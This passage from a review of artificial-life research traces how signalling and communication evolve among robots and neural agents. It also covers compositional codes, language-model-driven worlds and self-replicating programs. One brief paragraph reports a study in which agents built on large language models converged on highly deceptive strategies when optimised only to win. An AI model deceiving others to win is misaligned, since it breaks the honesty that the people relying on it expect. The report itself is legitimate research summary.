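| Clones | Individual | Higher | Light on food or, less reliably, on poison |
| Unrelated | Colony | Higher | Light on food or, less reliably, on poison |
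| Unrelated | Individual | Lower | Light away from food |

Floreano and colleagues measured signalling as the share of their time near food that robots spent lit, minus the share of their time near poison that they spent lit. Robots lit for 90% of their time near food and 10% of their time near poison would score 0.8. To measure the response, the researchers placed each robot half a metre from a lit, stationary one and recorded whether it moved closer or further away.

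Among clones under colony selection, the two measures matched. Robots approached blue light in all 12 runs where it marked food and avoided it in seven of the eight where it marked poison. Populations that marked food had a higher mean score, about 260 against 197 for those that marked poison, probably because a robot can keep signalling while it eats. Yet no population switched from one system to the other in the last 200 generations. If a few robots in a poison-marking population had started lighting up at food, they would have driven away companions that had evolved to avoid blue.

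Poison signals were weaker in the two combinations where only one factor favoured cooperation. Robots that used them lit up on detecting poison 18% of the time among clones under individual selection and 24% of the time among unrelated robots under colony selection, compared with 82% among clones under colony selection. Four of these populations did later switch to marking food, presumably because they lost less by giving up a weak signal.

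Unrelated robots under individual selection evolved what Floreano and colleagues call deceptive signalling. In all 20 runs they tended to shine their lights when far from the food, and in 17 runs robots were still attracted to blue light. These colonies scored lower than colonies with disabled lights.

### Why relatedness matters

A small example shows how the same light can be worth evolving among clones and not among strangers. Suppose two robots search for food and are equally likely to find it first. If the finder stays dark, it gets 10 points and the other robot gets 4. If the finder lights up, crowding costs it 2 points, so it gets 8, while the other robot gains 5 and gets 9. Averaged over both roles, a robot's score is:

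| | Partner lights up | Partner stays dark |
|---|---|---|
| Robot lights up | 8.5 | 6 |
| Robot stays dark | 9.5 | 7 |

A robot earns one point more by staying dark than by lighting up, whatever its partner does. Staying dark therefore spreads when unrelated robots are selected individually, even though two robots that light up would earn 8.5 points each and two that stay dark earn only 7. Clones always follow the same strategy, so one never lights up while its partner stays dark, and lighting up wins because it gives both the higher score.

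For cases in between, let r be the relatedness of the two robots, from 0 for strangers to 1 for clones. Lighting up spreads when

rb > c

where b is the benefit to the partner and c is the cost to the finder. Biologists call this Hamilton's rule. Here b is 5 and c is 2, so r has to exceed 0.4.

Colony selection can favour light signals even among unrelated robots. Pairs in which neither robot signals average 7 points per robot, pairs with one signaller average 7.75, and pairs with two average 8.5, so a program that breeds from the best pairs favours those with more signallers. But when the program selects a pair with only one signaller, the other robot also becomes a parent, which slows the spread of signalling.

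### How a signal gets started

The example assumes that robots already respond to the light. That is a problem because, as the biologist John Maynard Smith put it, "a signal will not be understood the first time it is made" (quoted in Quinn, 2001, *Evolving Communication without Dedicated Communication Channels*).

If robots ignore blue light, a mutant that emits it when on food gains nothing, because no other robots come. Approaching blue light doesn't help a mutant either if the light appears equally often everywhere. Selection therefore preserves neither mutation until the other appears, and if each occurs in one robot in a thousand, both occur together in about one in a million. Some modellers supply the first signallers themselves. The simulation in *Signalling and the Evolution of Cooperative Foraging in Dynamic Environments* began with eight signallers among 512 individuals, because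 signalling was not viable below a small threshold.

Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2009), in *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests*, showed a way around the problem. They made unrelated robots switch their lights on and off at random. As the robots evolved to find food and stay there, their blue light became more concentrated near the food than elsewhere, from the third generation on. After generation 9, the robots were attracted to the light. It was only a cue, but a robot that followed it could find food faster.

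Once robots respond to a cue, selection can act on when each robot gives it off and turn the cue into a signal. The response can also come first, because a sender can exploit one that evolved for another purpose. Quinn gives the example of a water mite species whose males court by vibrating their legs, which triggers a response that females use to locate prey.

A related difficulty is that most theories of how communication systems arise depend on feedback about whether a message succeeded, but giving that feedback already requires communication. *Exploiting individual differences to bootstrap communication* (2025) presents a model in which a system arises without this feedback, from differences in behaviour among the individuals of a large population. The difficulty is less serious for evolving robots, since a higher or lower score acts as feedback without any robot having to send a message.

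### Hiding food from rivals

In a second experiment, Mitri and colleagues let the use of the light evolve among unrelated robots under individual selection. To measure how much the light revealed, they ranked the four parts of each robot's field of view from most to least blue and recorded how often the food lay in each. If p₁ to p₄ are these proportions, the information in the light is

I = (ln 4 − H) / ln 4, where H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

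When the light is unrelated to the food's direction, each proportion is a quarter and I is 0. When the food always lies in the bluest direction, I is 1. If it lies there half the time and in each of the other three directions a sixth of the time, I is about 0.10.

Information peaked at 0.12 in generation 16, while the robots were still using their lights almost at random. It then fell, because robots that lit up near the food attracted many others and left fewer descendants. After generation 52, robots were much less likely to light up near the food than near the poison.

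However, the light never became completely uninformative, and robots were still slightly attracted to blue light at generation 500. Mitri and colleagues attribute this to weakening selection. Shining at the food puts a robot at a disadvantage only if others respond, and robots responded less as the light became less informative.

Mutation might also have kept restoring light emission, so the researchers cut the mutation rate a hundredfold from generation 250. Robots then shone near food 8% of the time instead of 12%, but their light provided no less information because more robots now stayed near the food. Weak selection also allowed the robots' behavior to vary. In the last ten generations, about 61% of robots never shone near food, while 11% did so more than half the time.

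These results suggest a milder reading of the "deception" in the 2007 experiment. A robot that shines everywhere except at the food may be concealing the food without luring other robots away. The best evidence that the lights misled other robots is that colonies did worse with lights than without them.

*Evolving Deception* (2026) reports that agents built on large language models converged on highly deceptive strategies when optimised only to win. These agents had language from the start, so the result concerns their use of language rather than its origin.

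### Different systems from the same start

In *Historical contingency affects signaling strategies and competitive abilities in evolving populations*, Wischmann, Floreano and Keller (2012) gave robots two colours, blue and green, and removed the poison. Robots could detect the food only when on top of it. Twenty populations evolved in groups of 20 clones for 1,000 generations under identical conditions.

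In every population, robots evolved to show one colour on the food. This was the only signal in 11 populations, but in the other nine, robots also showed the second colour away from the food, which Wischmann and colleagues interpret as a signal that no food is present. The researchers tested this by blocking each colour in turn. Blocking the food colour lowered scores in both groups of populations, while blocking the second colour away from food lowered them only in the group that had evolved to use it. Both signals were therefore useful in these nine populations, although the test does not show exactly how robots responded to the second one.

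The groups diverged within ten generations. In the nine two-signal populations, the second colour became common away from food before the first became common on food, and the second colour was useful almost from the beginning. The outcome depended on which mutations happened to come first, and it lasted even though the one-signal populations scored about 15% higher on average.

Wischmann and colleagues then put ten robots from one population in an arena with ten from another. The scores of one-signal populations fell by 44% and those of two-signal populations by only 16%, so the two-signal populations now scored higher. None of the populations had evolved against outsiders, so selection could not have favoured this robustness directly. One possible reason for the reversal is that some one-signal robots approached rivals showing the right colour in the wrong place.

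### Signals without a channel

All of these agents had a light, a sound or an output that had no use except signalling. Quinn objected that such a channel presupposes part of what a model of the origin of communication should explain. Quinn's simulated robots had only wheels and eight proximity sensors with a range of 5 cm. A pair had ten seconds to travel 25 cm together without colliding or losing contact, and both robots got the same score. The robots were round, so neither could sense which way the other was facing, and they had to settle who would lead.

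The robots succeeded in 27 of 30 runs. In the one run Quinn analysed in detail, both robots turn on the spot until one faces the other. That robot moves up close and rocks back and forth. Its partner turns to face it, then reverses away, and the first robot follows. Quinn traced this behaviour through the evolved network. A robot reverses if the sensor near its left wheel registers something very close for three steps in a row before its front sensor responds. Otherwise it moves forward and starts rocking.

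The rocking began as collision avoidance. By generation 20, robots drove in straight lines. Between generations 50 and 100 they evolved to avoid collisions, but pairs that met head-on got stuck, edging forwards and backwards. By generation 110, some robots backed away after staying close to their partners for a long time, and the partners, no longer blocked, rolled after them. Later robots evolved ways to provoke this retreat.

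Arranz, Noble and Silverman, in *The origins of communication revisited*, repeated the experiment with different sensors and with lists of rules instead of neural networks. The same dance evolved, but they consider it a borderline case of signalling. They compare it to a driver who keeps circling the block and a passenger who comes out on seeing the car pass. The two coordinate, but the driver signals only by honking. Arranz and colleagues looked for evidence that selection had exaggerated the rocking to make it clearer. When they gave the robots a little memory, the rocking doubled in size in some runs, but there was no general trend and those runs were not the most successful.

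Quinn's experiment answers the objection that the communication channel was built in. There is weaker evidence that selection shaped the rocking for its effect on the partner. Arranz and colleagues suspect that the task is the reason, because two robots that start side by side in an empty world have little information to exchange.

*The evolution of behavioral cues and signaling in displaced communication* (Bernard, Wischmann and colleagues, 2023) describes a simulation in which a sender and a receiver move around a circle with a nest and five feeding sites, one of which has food in each trial. Only the sender can detect the food, but the pair's score depends on how long the receiver spends there. The receiver can detect the sender's signal only when both are in the nest. The sender can vary the signal's strength continuously, which gives it an obvious way to indicate which site has food.

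The researchers evolved 40 populations for 25,000 generations. Pairs scored 0.47 with communication and about 0.2 without it. They did not use signal strength, since scores barely changed when the researchers removed the differences in strength. When the researchers shifted the start of the signal, however, 38 of the 40 populations did worse. A sender that finds food at a nearby site returns to the nest sooner, and receivers had evolved to use the delay. Since the sender earned nothing for its own foraging, selection could favour its movements only through their effect on the receiver, which makes this a stronger case for signalling than Quinn's dance.

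Bernard and colleagues then forced senders to move at a fixed speed in one direction, which made the timing useless. All 40 populations evolved to use signal strength and reached a higher score, 0.51, but communication took about 42 times as many generations to appear. The unconstrained populations also had a built-in channel, but they first evolved a code that used a cue from movement, and none ever switched to the better system.

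*The value of information and the emergence of communication in evolved e-puck robots* (2026) also examines how much robots can gain from communicating. To isolate the effect of the value of a signal's information, it uses teams of genetically identical robots and selects whole teams, conditions that the earlier experiments had shown to be favourable.

### What the experimenter supplies

Controlled experiments can answer questions that observation leaves open. Researchers can test whether signalling is beneficial by disabling the lights, and whether a particular colour matters by blocking it. No comparable tests support the reports of messages in JaxLife and Werld.

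The experimenter supplies most of the conditions in these experiments, including a fitness score in all those described here except Werner and Dyer's. Floreano and colleagues awarded the points, gave every agent the same lifespan, cloned the chosen genomes and sorted the clones into colonies. Quinn gave both partners the same score, and Bernard and colleagues scored the sender entirely on the receiver's success. Such experiments show what evolves once agents have shared or conflicting interests and something to communicate, but not how often those circumstances would arise in a free-running world.

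In Bejjani and colleagues' simulation, a child appears directly behind its parent, so neighbours are often relatives even though no experimenter groups them. But relatives that live side by side also compete for the same food, which can cancel the benefit of helping each other.

In *How to Make Swarms Open-Ended*, Witkowski and Ikegami (2019) describe agents that have neural networks, move through three-dimensional space, die when their energy runs out and reproduce when they have enough. The agents evolved to follow one another's signals and found invisible energy sources more effectively as a swarm. *Emergence of Swarming Behavior* tests how stable such signalling is when it uses energy. The researchers silenced five agents by changing only the connections to their signal output. These agents saved energy and could still follow the others. Silent agents gradually replaced the signallers,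 and the swarm disappeared as the signals did.

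## Whether evolved signals amount to language

Most of the systems that evolved in these experiments consist of one or two signals, such as a light that marks food. Whether any of them could count as a language depends on what distinguishes language from other signals. In 1960 the linguist Charles Hockett proposed a list of "design features" of human language, and researchers can test simulated agents for several of them.

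A word is arbitrary if it need not resemble what it stands for, so its users could have settled on a different one. Evolved signals are often arbitrary. In experiments by Floreano and colleagues, for example, blue light came to mark food in some colonies and poison in others. Displacement is communication about things that are not present. Few animals can do this, and honeybees are the best-known example. But it evolved readily in the simulation by Bernard and colleagues, where receivers waiting in a nest found out which distant site had food.

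Productivity, the ability to produce and understand messages that nobody has used before, is harder to achieve, and a fixed list of signals does not allow it. Human languages achieve it largely through compositionality, in which parts of a message carry parts of its meaning. Anyone who understands "red square" and "blue circle" can then also understand "red circle". Signals need not be compositional, since a single alarm call can qualify even under the stricter definition in *The Transition from Animal to Linguistic Communication*, which also requires the receiver's response to have evolved. Compositionality is therefore the main thing to look for, once it is clear that the messages have an effect.

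### Testing whether agents use a channel

Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, distinguish positive signalling from positive listening. An agent shows positive signalling if its messages are statistically related to what it observes or does, and positive listening if the messages it receives change its behaviour. Either can occur without the other. Werld's hunger broadcasts are at most evidence of positive signalling, while JaxLife's saliency measure can detect positive listening at most.

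Lowe and colleagues trained pairs of agents on a simple game. In each round, both agents see tables of the rewards that every combination of their actions would bring, exchange messages, and then act at the same time. The tables change at random from round to round. The researchers measured how much an agent's message m reveals about its own next action a:

SC = Σ p(a, m) ln [p(a, m) / (p(a) p(m))]

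Speaker consistency, a sum over all pairs of actions and messages, is 0 if messages and actions are unrelated. With two equally common actions, it is ln 2, or about 0.69, if the message always reveals the action. In games with two actions, the agents reached 0.20, and a plot of their choices seemed to show one agent announcing its next move.

The researchers then trained other agents in the same way but replaced every message with a random one before it arrived. Speaker consistency was still 0.20, although the original messages could no longer influence the other agent. Even when the channel worked normally, changing a message made almost no difference to the other agent's action in 89% of two-action games and 99.9% of eight-action games.

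The agents' messages varied with their actions because both came from the same hidden layer, which training had organised according to the best action. Almost any message computed from such a layer will vary with the action, even if the weights that produce the message are random. When Lowe and colleagues used separate networks for actions and messages, speaker consistency fell to 0.03. Cangelosi and Parisi had explained the helpful labels in their mushroom world as a similar by-product. Agents in free-running worlds also tend to use one network for both actions and messages, so their messages will probably track their behaviour whether or not other agents respond to them.

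One way to test whether agents use their signals is to disrupt the channel and measure how much worse the agents perform. Silencing the channel can mislead, because a network that has never experienced silence may behave erratically when every message becomes zero, even if the messages contained no useful information. Comparing agents that have a channel with agents that never had one avoids this problem, but *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020) explains that a channel's extra capacity may help agents learn even if they never communicate. A cleaner method is to scramble the messages, so that agents still receive the usual kinds of message but without the usual connection to events. Another is to change one message, keep everything else the same, and see whether the receiver acts differently.

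In *Self-Regulation through Communication in Evolved Neural Agents*, Nunley (2026) evolved pairs of identical agents that had to reach the right kind of cover before a predator struck. Only one agent in each pair received a warning of which cover was safe. Each agent could hear its own calls and its partner's. From more than 2,000 evolutionary runs, Nunley selected the 112 agents that survived every attack in their evaluation trials.

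Blocking the partner's calls cut survival from 1.0 to about 0.58 in all three main types of agent, so the calls passed on useful information. But in 22 agents, blocking their own calls cut survival even further, to 0.40, because these agents used the sound of their own calls to keep moving. An experimenter who silenced the whole channel would have seen survival drop to 0.23 and could easily have attributed all of the loss to communication between partners.

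In *Jevolution*, Huang, Hooda and Gupta (2026) switched signals on and off in a simulated world of rabbits and wolves where no score decides which animals reproduce. A ready-made AI model controls the animals, and rabbits can send the messages "danger", "food" and "follow". In six pairs of runs, the average difference in rabbit numbers with and without signals, on a normalised scale, was −0.01, with a 95% interval from −0.08 to 0.06. Signals might have helped a little, harmed a little or done nothing. Signalling also uses energy, so a clear difference would have needed a further control to separate the effect of the information from that of the energy saved when signals were off. Huang and colleagues add that even a clear difference would not be evidence of a learned language, because the vocabulary was supplied in advance.

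### Measuring structure

If agents do use their messages, the next step is to find out whether the messages have meaningful parts. The standard measure is topographic similarity, which is high when similar meanings have similar messages. In *Compositionality and Generalization in Emergent Languages*, Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2020) take every pair of meanings and count how many attributes differ between them, and how many symbols one would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one of their messages into the other. Topographic similarity is the rank correlation between these two sets of distances, so it compares their order and not their exact sizes.

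Suppose agents talk about two colours and two shapes, using two-letter messages:

| Meaning | Structured code | Arbitrary code |
|---|---|---|
| Red circle | mx | mx |
| Red square | my | ny |
| Blue circle | nx | nx |
| Blue square | ny | my |

In the structured code, the first letter gives the colour and the second gives the shape. The arbitrary code swaps the messages for the two squares, so that m means red in a message about a circle but blue in a message about a square. The six pairs of meanings have these distances:

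| Pair | Between meanings | Structured messages | Arbitrary messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red circle, red square | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Red circle, blue circle | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Red circle, blue square | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Red square, blue circle | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Red square, blue square | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Blue circle, blue square | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Every column has four 1s and two 2s. The 1s share ranks 1 to 4, an average of 2.5, and the 2s share ranks 5 and 6, an average of 5.5. The mean rank is 3.5, so the deviation is −1 for each 1 and +2 for each 2. The correlation is the sum of the products of the paired deviations, divided by 12, the sum of the squared deviations in any one column. This is (4 × 1 + 2 × 4)/12 = 1 for the structured code and (2 × 1 − 4 × 2)/12 = −0.5 for the arbitrary code.

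There are 24 ways to assign these four messages to the four meanings. Eight are fully structured and score 1, while the other 16 score −0.5, so a population that picked a code at random would have a one in three chance of a perfect score. A convincing test therefore needs many more meanings. Most of the evolved systems described so far cannot be tested this way at all, because they have only two signals, which make one pair, and a correlation needs several.

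The measure is also imperfect in larger worlds. *Communication between Frozen Large Language Models via Prompt Optimization* (2026) notes that even a perfect code can score below 1. For example, the messages "abc" and "bca" differ in every position, but two edits turn the first into the second, by deleting the "a" and adding it at the end. The paper therefore reports each score as a fraction of what a perfect code would get. *Information Structure in Mappings* (2025) points out that such measures treat some kinds of variation as a lack of structure, although natural languages have many words with several meanings. So a low score does not prove that a code has no structure.

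### What trained agents do

Networks trained by gradient descent are the strongest comparison available because they can learn far larger codes than the small evolved networks in the robot experiments, but even they do not easily develop structured codes.

Kottur, Moura and colleagues (2017), in *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog*, trained two agents on a question-and-answer game about 64 objects, each with one of four colours, four shapes and four styles. The answerer sees an object, while the questioner knows which two attributes it has to find out. They exchange single symbols over two rounds, and then the questioner guesses. Both get the same reward. The researchers trained the agents on 80% of the objects, tested them on the rest, and repeated the experiment with tighter limits:

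| Questioner's symbols | Answerer's symbols | Answerer has memory | Both attributes right on new objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 64 | Yes | 25.6% |
| 3 | 12 | Yes | 38.5% |
| 3 | 4 | No | 74.4% |

The agents got every training object right in all three versions. When each agent had 64 symbols, the answerer mostly ignored the questions and gave every object its own pair of symbols, which was little use for objects outside the training set. With 3 and 12 symbols, the answerer's second symbol had no meaning apart from the first. A compositional code appeared only in the last version, where the questioner used X to ask about colour, Y about shape and Z about style, and each answer had a consistent meaning for a given question.

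Several codes earned full reward in training, and the agents developed a compositional one only after the researchers had blocked the alternatives. The last version both reduced the answerer's vocabulary and removed its memory, so it is unclear from this experiment which change mattered more.

Chaabouni and colleagues suspected that such failures were largely due to the small number of objects. In their game, a sender describes an object with two to four attributes, each with 4 to 100 possible values, and a receiver must reconstruct it. The researchers kept 10% of the combinations out of training. When there were enough possible objects, agents described the new combinations almost perfectly.

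However, codes that worked for new combinations were often not compositional. Accuracy on new combinations was significantly correlated with at least one of three measures of compositionality in only four of 141 versions of the game. In one version, topographic similarity, one of these measures, ranged from 0.11 to 0.64 among codes with over 98% accuracy.

The researchers analyzed one of these codes, which used three-symbol messages to describe two attributes. The receiver could work out the first attribute 89% of the time from the third symbol alone, and the second attribute 68% of the time from the second symbol alone. The first symbol was almost useless by itself but resolved the cases that the other two left ambiguous.

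These results make correct responses to new combinations a less reliable test for language. Such responses show productivity, but the agent's code may still have no symbols with fixed meanings. It is safer to infer that a code with fixed meanings will work for new combinations. Chaabouni and colleagues also measured how far each position in a message was informative about only one attribute, and 90% of the codes that scored above 0.5 had more than 80% accuracy on new combinations.

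Work from 2025 and 2026 has added more natural settings and larger populations. In *From Grunts to Grammar*, Piriyajitakonkij, Pan and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of agents to forage on a five-by-five grid. Each agent could see the value of only one of two items, and both had to pick up the more valuable one at the same time. At every step, each agent sent one of four symbols. Pairs succeeded more than 95% of the time, but an agent that had trained with one partner failed when paired with a copy of itself, because it had learned to understand its partner's code but not its own. Human speakers can understand whatever they can say, a design feature Hockett called interchangeability. The researchers encouraged it by having agents also practise with themselves. In another game, agents sent messages about where and when they had seen an item earlier, an ability known as displacement.

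Agents can communicate successfully without sharing one code. Toquebiau, Botoko Ekila and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication*, trained groups of ten agents to pick out one photograph of a face from ten. When every agent both spoke and listened, they succeeded 97% of the time, and two agents had an 83% chance of using the same symbol for the same scene. When half the agents only spoke and half only listened, they succeeded 89% of the time, but the chance of using the same symbol was 14%, because the listeners had learned a separate code for each speaker. The researchers also built in a drive to imitate speakers, which helped the agents that both spoke and listened to agree on symbols. Each message was a single symbol, so the codes had no parts to combine.

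Giving each agent only part of the view may produce structure more reliably. In *Emergent Compositional Communication for Latent World Properties* (2026), several agents each see part of a video and send their own messages. Compositional codes appeared in 54% of runs with two agents and in all 80 runs with four. A single sender with as many possible messages as the four together developed a compositional code in only 7 of 20 runs. *Morpheme Induction for Emergent Language* (2025) searches messages for morphemes, the smallest recurring pieces that carry meaning. In the trained codes it examines, each morpheme tended to stand for about one element of meaning, which suggests some compositionality. But these results had no obvious correlation with topographic similarity, so whether a code looks structured can depend on the measure used.

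### Passing a code to new learners

Iterated learning is one explanation of why human languages have structure when many other codes work just as well. Simon Kirby and other researchers developed the idea in simulations and experiments. *Evolving language compositionality in a frequency-structured meaning space* (2026) describes a process in which a tutor teaches a pupil with no language, the pupil then becomes the tutor of a new pupil, and so on. Each pupil hears messages for only some of the possible meanings and has to work out the rest. This restriction is known as the bottleneck.

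Suppose there are ten colours and ten shapes, which make 100 meanings, and each pupil hears messages for a random 50 of them. If the code is arbitrary, the pupil cannot work out the messages for the other 50 and must invent them. On average, half of the original messages survive one generation, a quarter survive two, and about 3% survive five. A structured code has only 20 parts to learn, one for each colour and each shape. A sample of 50 messages has about a 99% chance of including every part, so the pupil can reconstruct the whole code. Arbitrary codes keep changing until, by chance, some part becomes regular enough to survive.

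Ease of learning is not enough, because the easiest code to learn uses the same word for everything. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) summarises a 2015 study by Kirby and colleagues in which languages degenerated when learners only passed them on, but became compositional when learners also had to use them to communicate.

Neural versions give broadly similar results. In *Compositional Languages Emerge in a Neural Iterated Learning Model* (2020), each generation of networks has to learn the code and use it in a game. *Emergent Communication for Understanding Human Language Evolution* (2022) reports that more compositional codes also appear when researchers repeatedly reset agents so that they must relearn the code, but that larger populations alone do not have this effect. According to *A Compressive-Expressive Communication Framework for Compositional Representations* (2025),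 however, the bottleneck in most neural versions limits how much a pupil can extract from each example instead of how many examples it sees.

The advantage for learners also appears without a chain of generations. Chaabouni and colleagues froze senders that had developed successful codes and trained new receivers to understand them. The more compositional the code, the faster new receivers learned it, with correlations as high as 0.87. In Toquebiau and colleagues' experiments, newcomers took about 10,000 interactions to learn the least widely shared codes and under 5,000 to learn the most widely shared ones. The more widely shared codes also used fewer symbols, which probably explains part of this advantage.

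### Evolved populations

No free-running evolved population is known to have passed a test for compositional structure in its signals. Most have not been tested, so this does not show that such populations are incapable of producing it.

The nearest candidate for language is in *On The Evolutionary Origin of Symbolic Communication*, which describes simulated robots on an island. Evolving equations controlled the robots instead of neural networks. At first the robots could not respond to one another's signals, and they reproduced only by chance. After about five million time steps, reproduction became more successful, and the strength of a robot's signal became closely correlated with its latitude. In one later robot, the signal equalled its latitude.

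This is an advance on a light that marks food, because a robot can use a continuously varying signal to report a latitude that no robot has reported before. The signal is productive in that narrow sense. But it is a single number with no parts, so a robot cannot combine it with anything else to make a different kind of statement.

Experiments that score agents have gone further in evolving the networks themselves. *A Signal-Centric Perspective on the Evolution of Symbolic Communication* (2021) used NEAT to evolve senders and receivers, which developed a working system of signals even when the channel was noisy. In *Co-evolution of language and agents in referential games* (2020), the architecture of the agents' networks evolves together with the code they use to communicate. Unlike free-running agents, the agents in both studies have a communication task.

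Iterated learning suggests one reason why structure might be rare in free-running worlds. In the world of Bejjani and colleagues, for example, a child inherits its parent's weights almost unchanged and learns nothing during its life. If these agents had a code, no child would have to reconstruct it from a few examples, so an arbitrary code would pass to the next generation as faithfully as a structured one. Polyworld's creatures, however, are born with random connection strengths, so they would have to learn any code.

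The agents may also have too little to communicate. In a world with few kinds of object, one signal for food and one for danger may be enough. A code that builds messages from parts becomes useful only when there are many combinations to distinguish. Agents without memory, like those of Bejjani and colleagues, could not combine successive signals in any case.

### Worlds that start with language

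In some recent artificial-life worlds, the agents converse a great deal because large language models control them. *OpenLife* (Masumori, Doi and colleagues, 2026) describes six such agents, which run on versions of Claude, Gemini, GPT and Gemma. They operate on the real internet instead of in a simulated world. Each agent has a long-term memory, a set of tools and a budget. Every call to a model uses some of the budget, and an agent that runs out counts as dead.

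Over about twelve weeks, the agents wrote essays, composed music and warned one another about scams. They also designed a system in which agents vouch for one another's identity with digital signatures. One published a book of its essays and sold a copy for $5. None earned enough to support itself, so the researchers began giving each agent $15 a day.

OpenLife's agents could use arbitrary words, discuss absent things and compose new sentences from the first day because their models had been trained on human writing. Language was therefore built into OpenLife and did not evolve there. The same applies to *TerraLingua*, where agents also have limited lifespans and can reproduce. It uses language models because they already contain broad knowledge of language and social life.

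Researchers can still use such worlds to study what happens to a language after it exists, such as whether a group develops its own vocabulary or style. In OpenLife, the agents' independent work became more distinct over time, but their conversations stayed so similar in content that a statistical measure barely distinguished one agent from another.

Even behaviour that looks spontaneous is hard to interpret in these worlds, because instructions in plain English can change it. The instructions in the software OpenLife runs on originally described each agent as a personal assistant with no independent goals. Masumori and colleagues removed this text and told the agents that they were "artificial life, living in the real world". The agents then started conversations much more often, and the researchers acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of the new instructions from anything that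 emerged by itself.

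## Self-replication that starts from random programs

Most simulations with evolving neural networks have a built-in "reproduce" action, so they cannot show whether reproduction would have arisen without one. Simulations of small computer programs can show this, because the same string of bytes can be both run as instructions and copied as data.

### A description used twice

In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann worked out how a machine could build a copy of itself. If the machine worked from a blueprint, the blueprint would seem to need a drawing of itself, which would need a smaller drawing, and so on. Von Neumann's solution was to use the blueprint twice. The machine first follows it as instructions to build a new machine, then copies it without interpreting it and attaches the copy to the new machine. Living cells use DNA in both ways, although nobody knew DNA's structure at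 the time.

Von Neumann designed a self-replicating machine for a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that change state according to the states of their neighbours. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (Cotler, Hongler and Hudcová, 2025) gives estimates of the machine's size that range from 50,000 to 200,000 cells. Christopher Langton later built a self-copying loop of only 86 cells. Both designs prove that self-replication is possible in a simple artificial world, but each was designed by a person and did not arise on its own.

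### Replicators with an author

Ray wrote the first replicator in Tierra by hand. It used 80 instructions to measure its own length, reserve a block of memory and copy itself there. Copying errors produced variants, and because shorter programs copied themselves faster, replicators of only 22 instructions eventually evolved. Parasites of 45 instructions also appeared, which had lost the code for copying and ran a neighbour's instead.

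Avida, a later system, also started from a handwritten ancestor, and it gives extra processing time to programs that solve logic problems. According to *Does self-replication imply evolvability?* (2015), Avida's designers assumed that replicators were too rare to find by chance. The ancestor had 15 instructions, drawn from a set of 26. If it were the only replicator of its length, a thousand processors each testing a million programs a second would need about 50,000 years to find it.

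*From Entropy to Information* (Adami and LaBar, 2015) tested a billion random programs, all of the same length, and found 58 that could replicate. *Origin of Life in a Digital Microcosm* (C G, LaBar and colleagues, 2017) tested every possible program of eight instructions, about 209 billion in all. Of these, 914 could replicate, while no program of seven instructions could. All 914 contained the same three built-in instructions, which allocate memory for an offspring, copy one instruction into it and split it off.

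### Random bytes in pairs

*Computational Life* (Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues, 2024) started with random programs instead of an ancestor and let them rewrite one another. Its main experiments use BFF, a variant of a deliberately minimal programming language. A program is a string of 64 bytes. Ten of the 256 possible byte values are instructions, and nearly all the others do nothing. The instructions use two pointers called heads. They can move a head along the string, add or subtract one, repeat a loop, or copy a byte from one head's position to the other's.

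A run starts with 131,072 random programs. In each epoch, the simulator pairs programs at random and joins each pair into one 128-byte string. It then runs the string from the first byte for at most 8,192 steps. Since the code and the data are the same bytes, the running program can overwrite itself or its partner. The simulator then cuts the string in half and returns both halves to the population, often called the soup. It never creates, removes or scores programs. In the standard runs, random mutation also changes 0.024% of the bytes.

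One replicator that arose in this way copies itself with the loop `[{.>]`. Both heads start on the first byte. The instruction `{` moves the write head one byte to the left, which wraps it around to the last byte of the partner. Then `.` copies the byte under the read head to that position, `>` moves the read head one byte to the right, and `]` repeats the loop unless the read head has reached a zero. After 64 rounds, the partner contains the first program backwards. This replicator is a palindrome, with `[[{.>]-]` at one end and `]-]>.{[[` at the other, so the backwards copy is the same program.

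To detect a takeover automatically, the researchers measured what they call high-order entropy:

high-order entropy = bits per byte implied by the byte frequencies − bits per byte after compression

The measure is the number of bits per byte implied by the byte frequencies, minus the number of bits per byte after compression. In a soup of random bytes, both numbers are close to 8, so the difference is about 0. If every program were a copy of one program with 64 different bytes, the frequencies would imply 6 bits per byte, but the soup would compress to almost nothing, so the measure would be close to 6. The researchers counted a value of at least 1 as a takeover, which happened within 16,000 epochs in 40% of 1,000 runs.

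The researchers also gave each of the 8.4 million bytes in one run an invisible tag that was copied along with the byte. The number of distinct tags normally falls slowly to about 3 million. When a replicator takes over, the number collapses because most bytes then descend from a few ancestors. The researchers used the tags to trace the first replicator to a single program at about epoch 2,355. That replicator could not handle zeros, which spread through the soup until a new family of replicators took over.

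A replicator might have been present by luck among the random programs at the start, or mutation might have assembled one. The researchers checked both possibilities with 1,000 runs of each kind:

| Starting population | Mutation | Epochs | Runs with a takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.024% | 16,000 | 40% |
| Random | 0.024% | 128 | 0.3% |
| Random, plus one handwritten replicator | 0.024% | 128 | 22% |
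| Random, with a fixed sequence of pairings | None | 16,000 | About 50% |

The short runs were long enough for an initial replicator to spread, though this happened in only about a fifth of the runs that started with one. If other replicators succeed equally often, 3 takeovers in 1,000 runs imply that about 14 runs had a replicator at or near the start, far too few to explain the 40%. Mutation isn't necessary either, since takeovers were slightly more common without it. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues concluded that replicators arise mostly because programs modify themselves and one another.

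### Finding a replicator and spreading it

Two years later, members of the same Google team revised that conclusion. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, had a test that could recognise a replicator before it took over. The test runs a program against random partners for five generations in several separate lines, and checks how many of its 64 bytes reappear reliably. The researchers could then compare the soup with methods that never let programs interact:

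| Method | Programs tested per replicator found |
|---|---|
| Soup of interacting programs | 5 million |
| New random programs, all byte values equally likely | 29 million |
| New random programs, half of the bytes instructions | 450,000 |
| The same, with the value 64 added to the instructions | 94,000 |

Adding the value 64 helps because it can place the heads exactly one program length apart, ready to copy. Generating a fresh random program changes far more bytes at a time than the soup does, so the researchers also tried gradual mutation. When they changed one byte in 200 and used the last mix of bytes in the table, they needed 1.9 million programs, still fewer than the soup needed.

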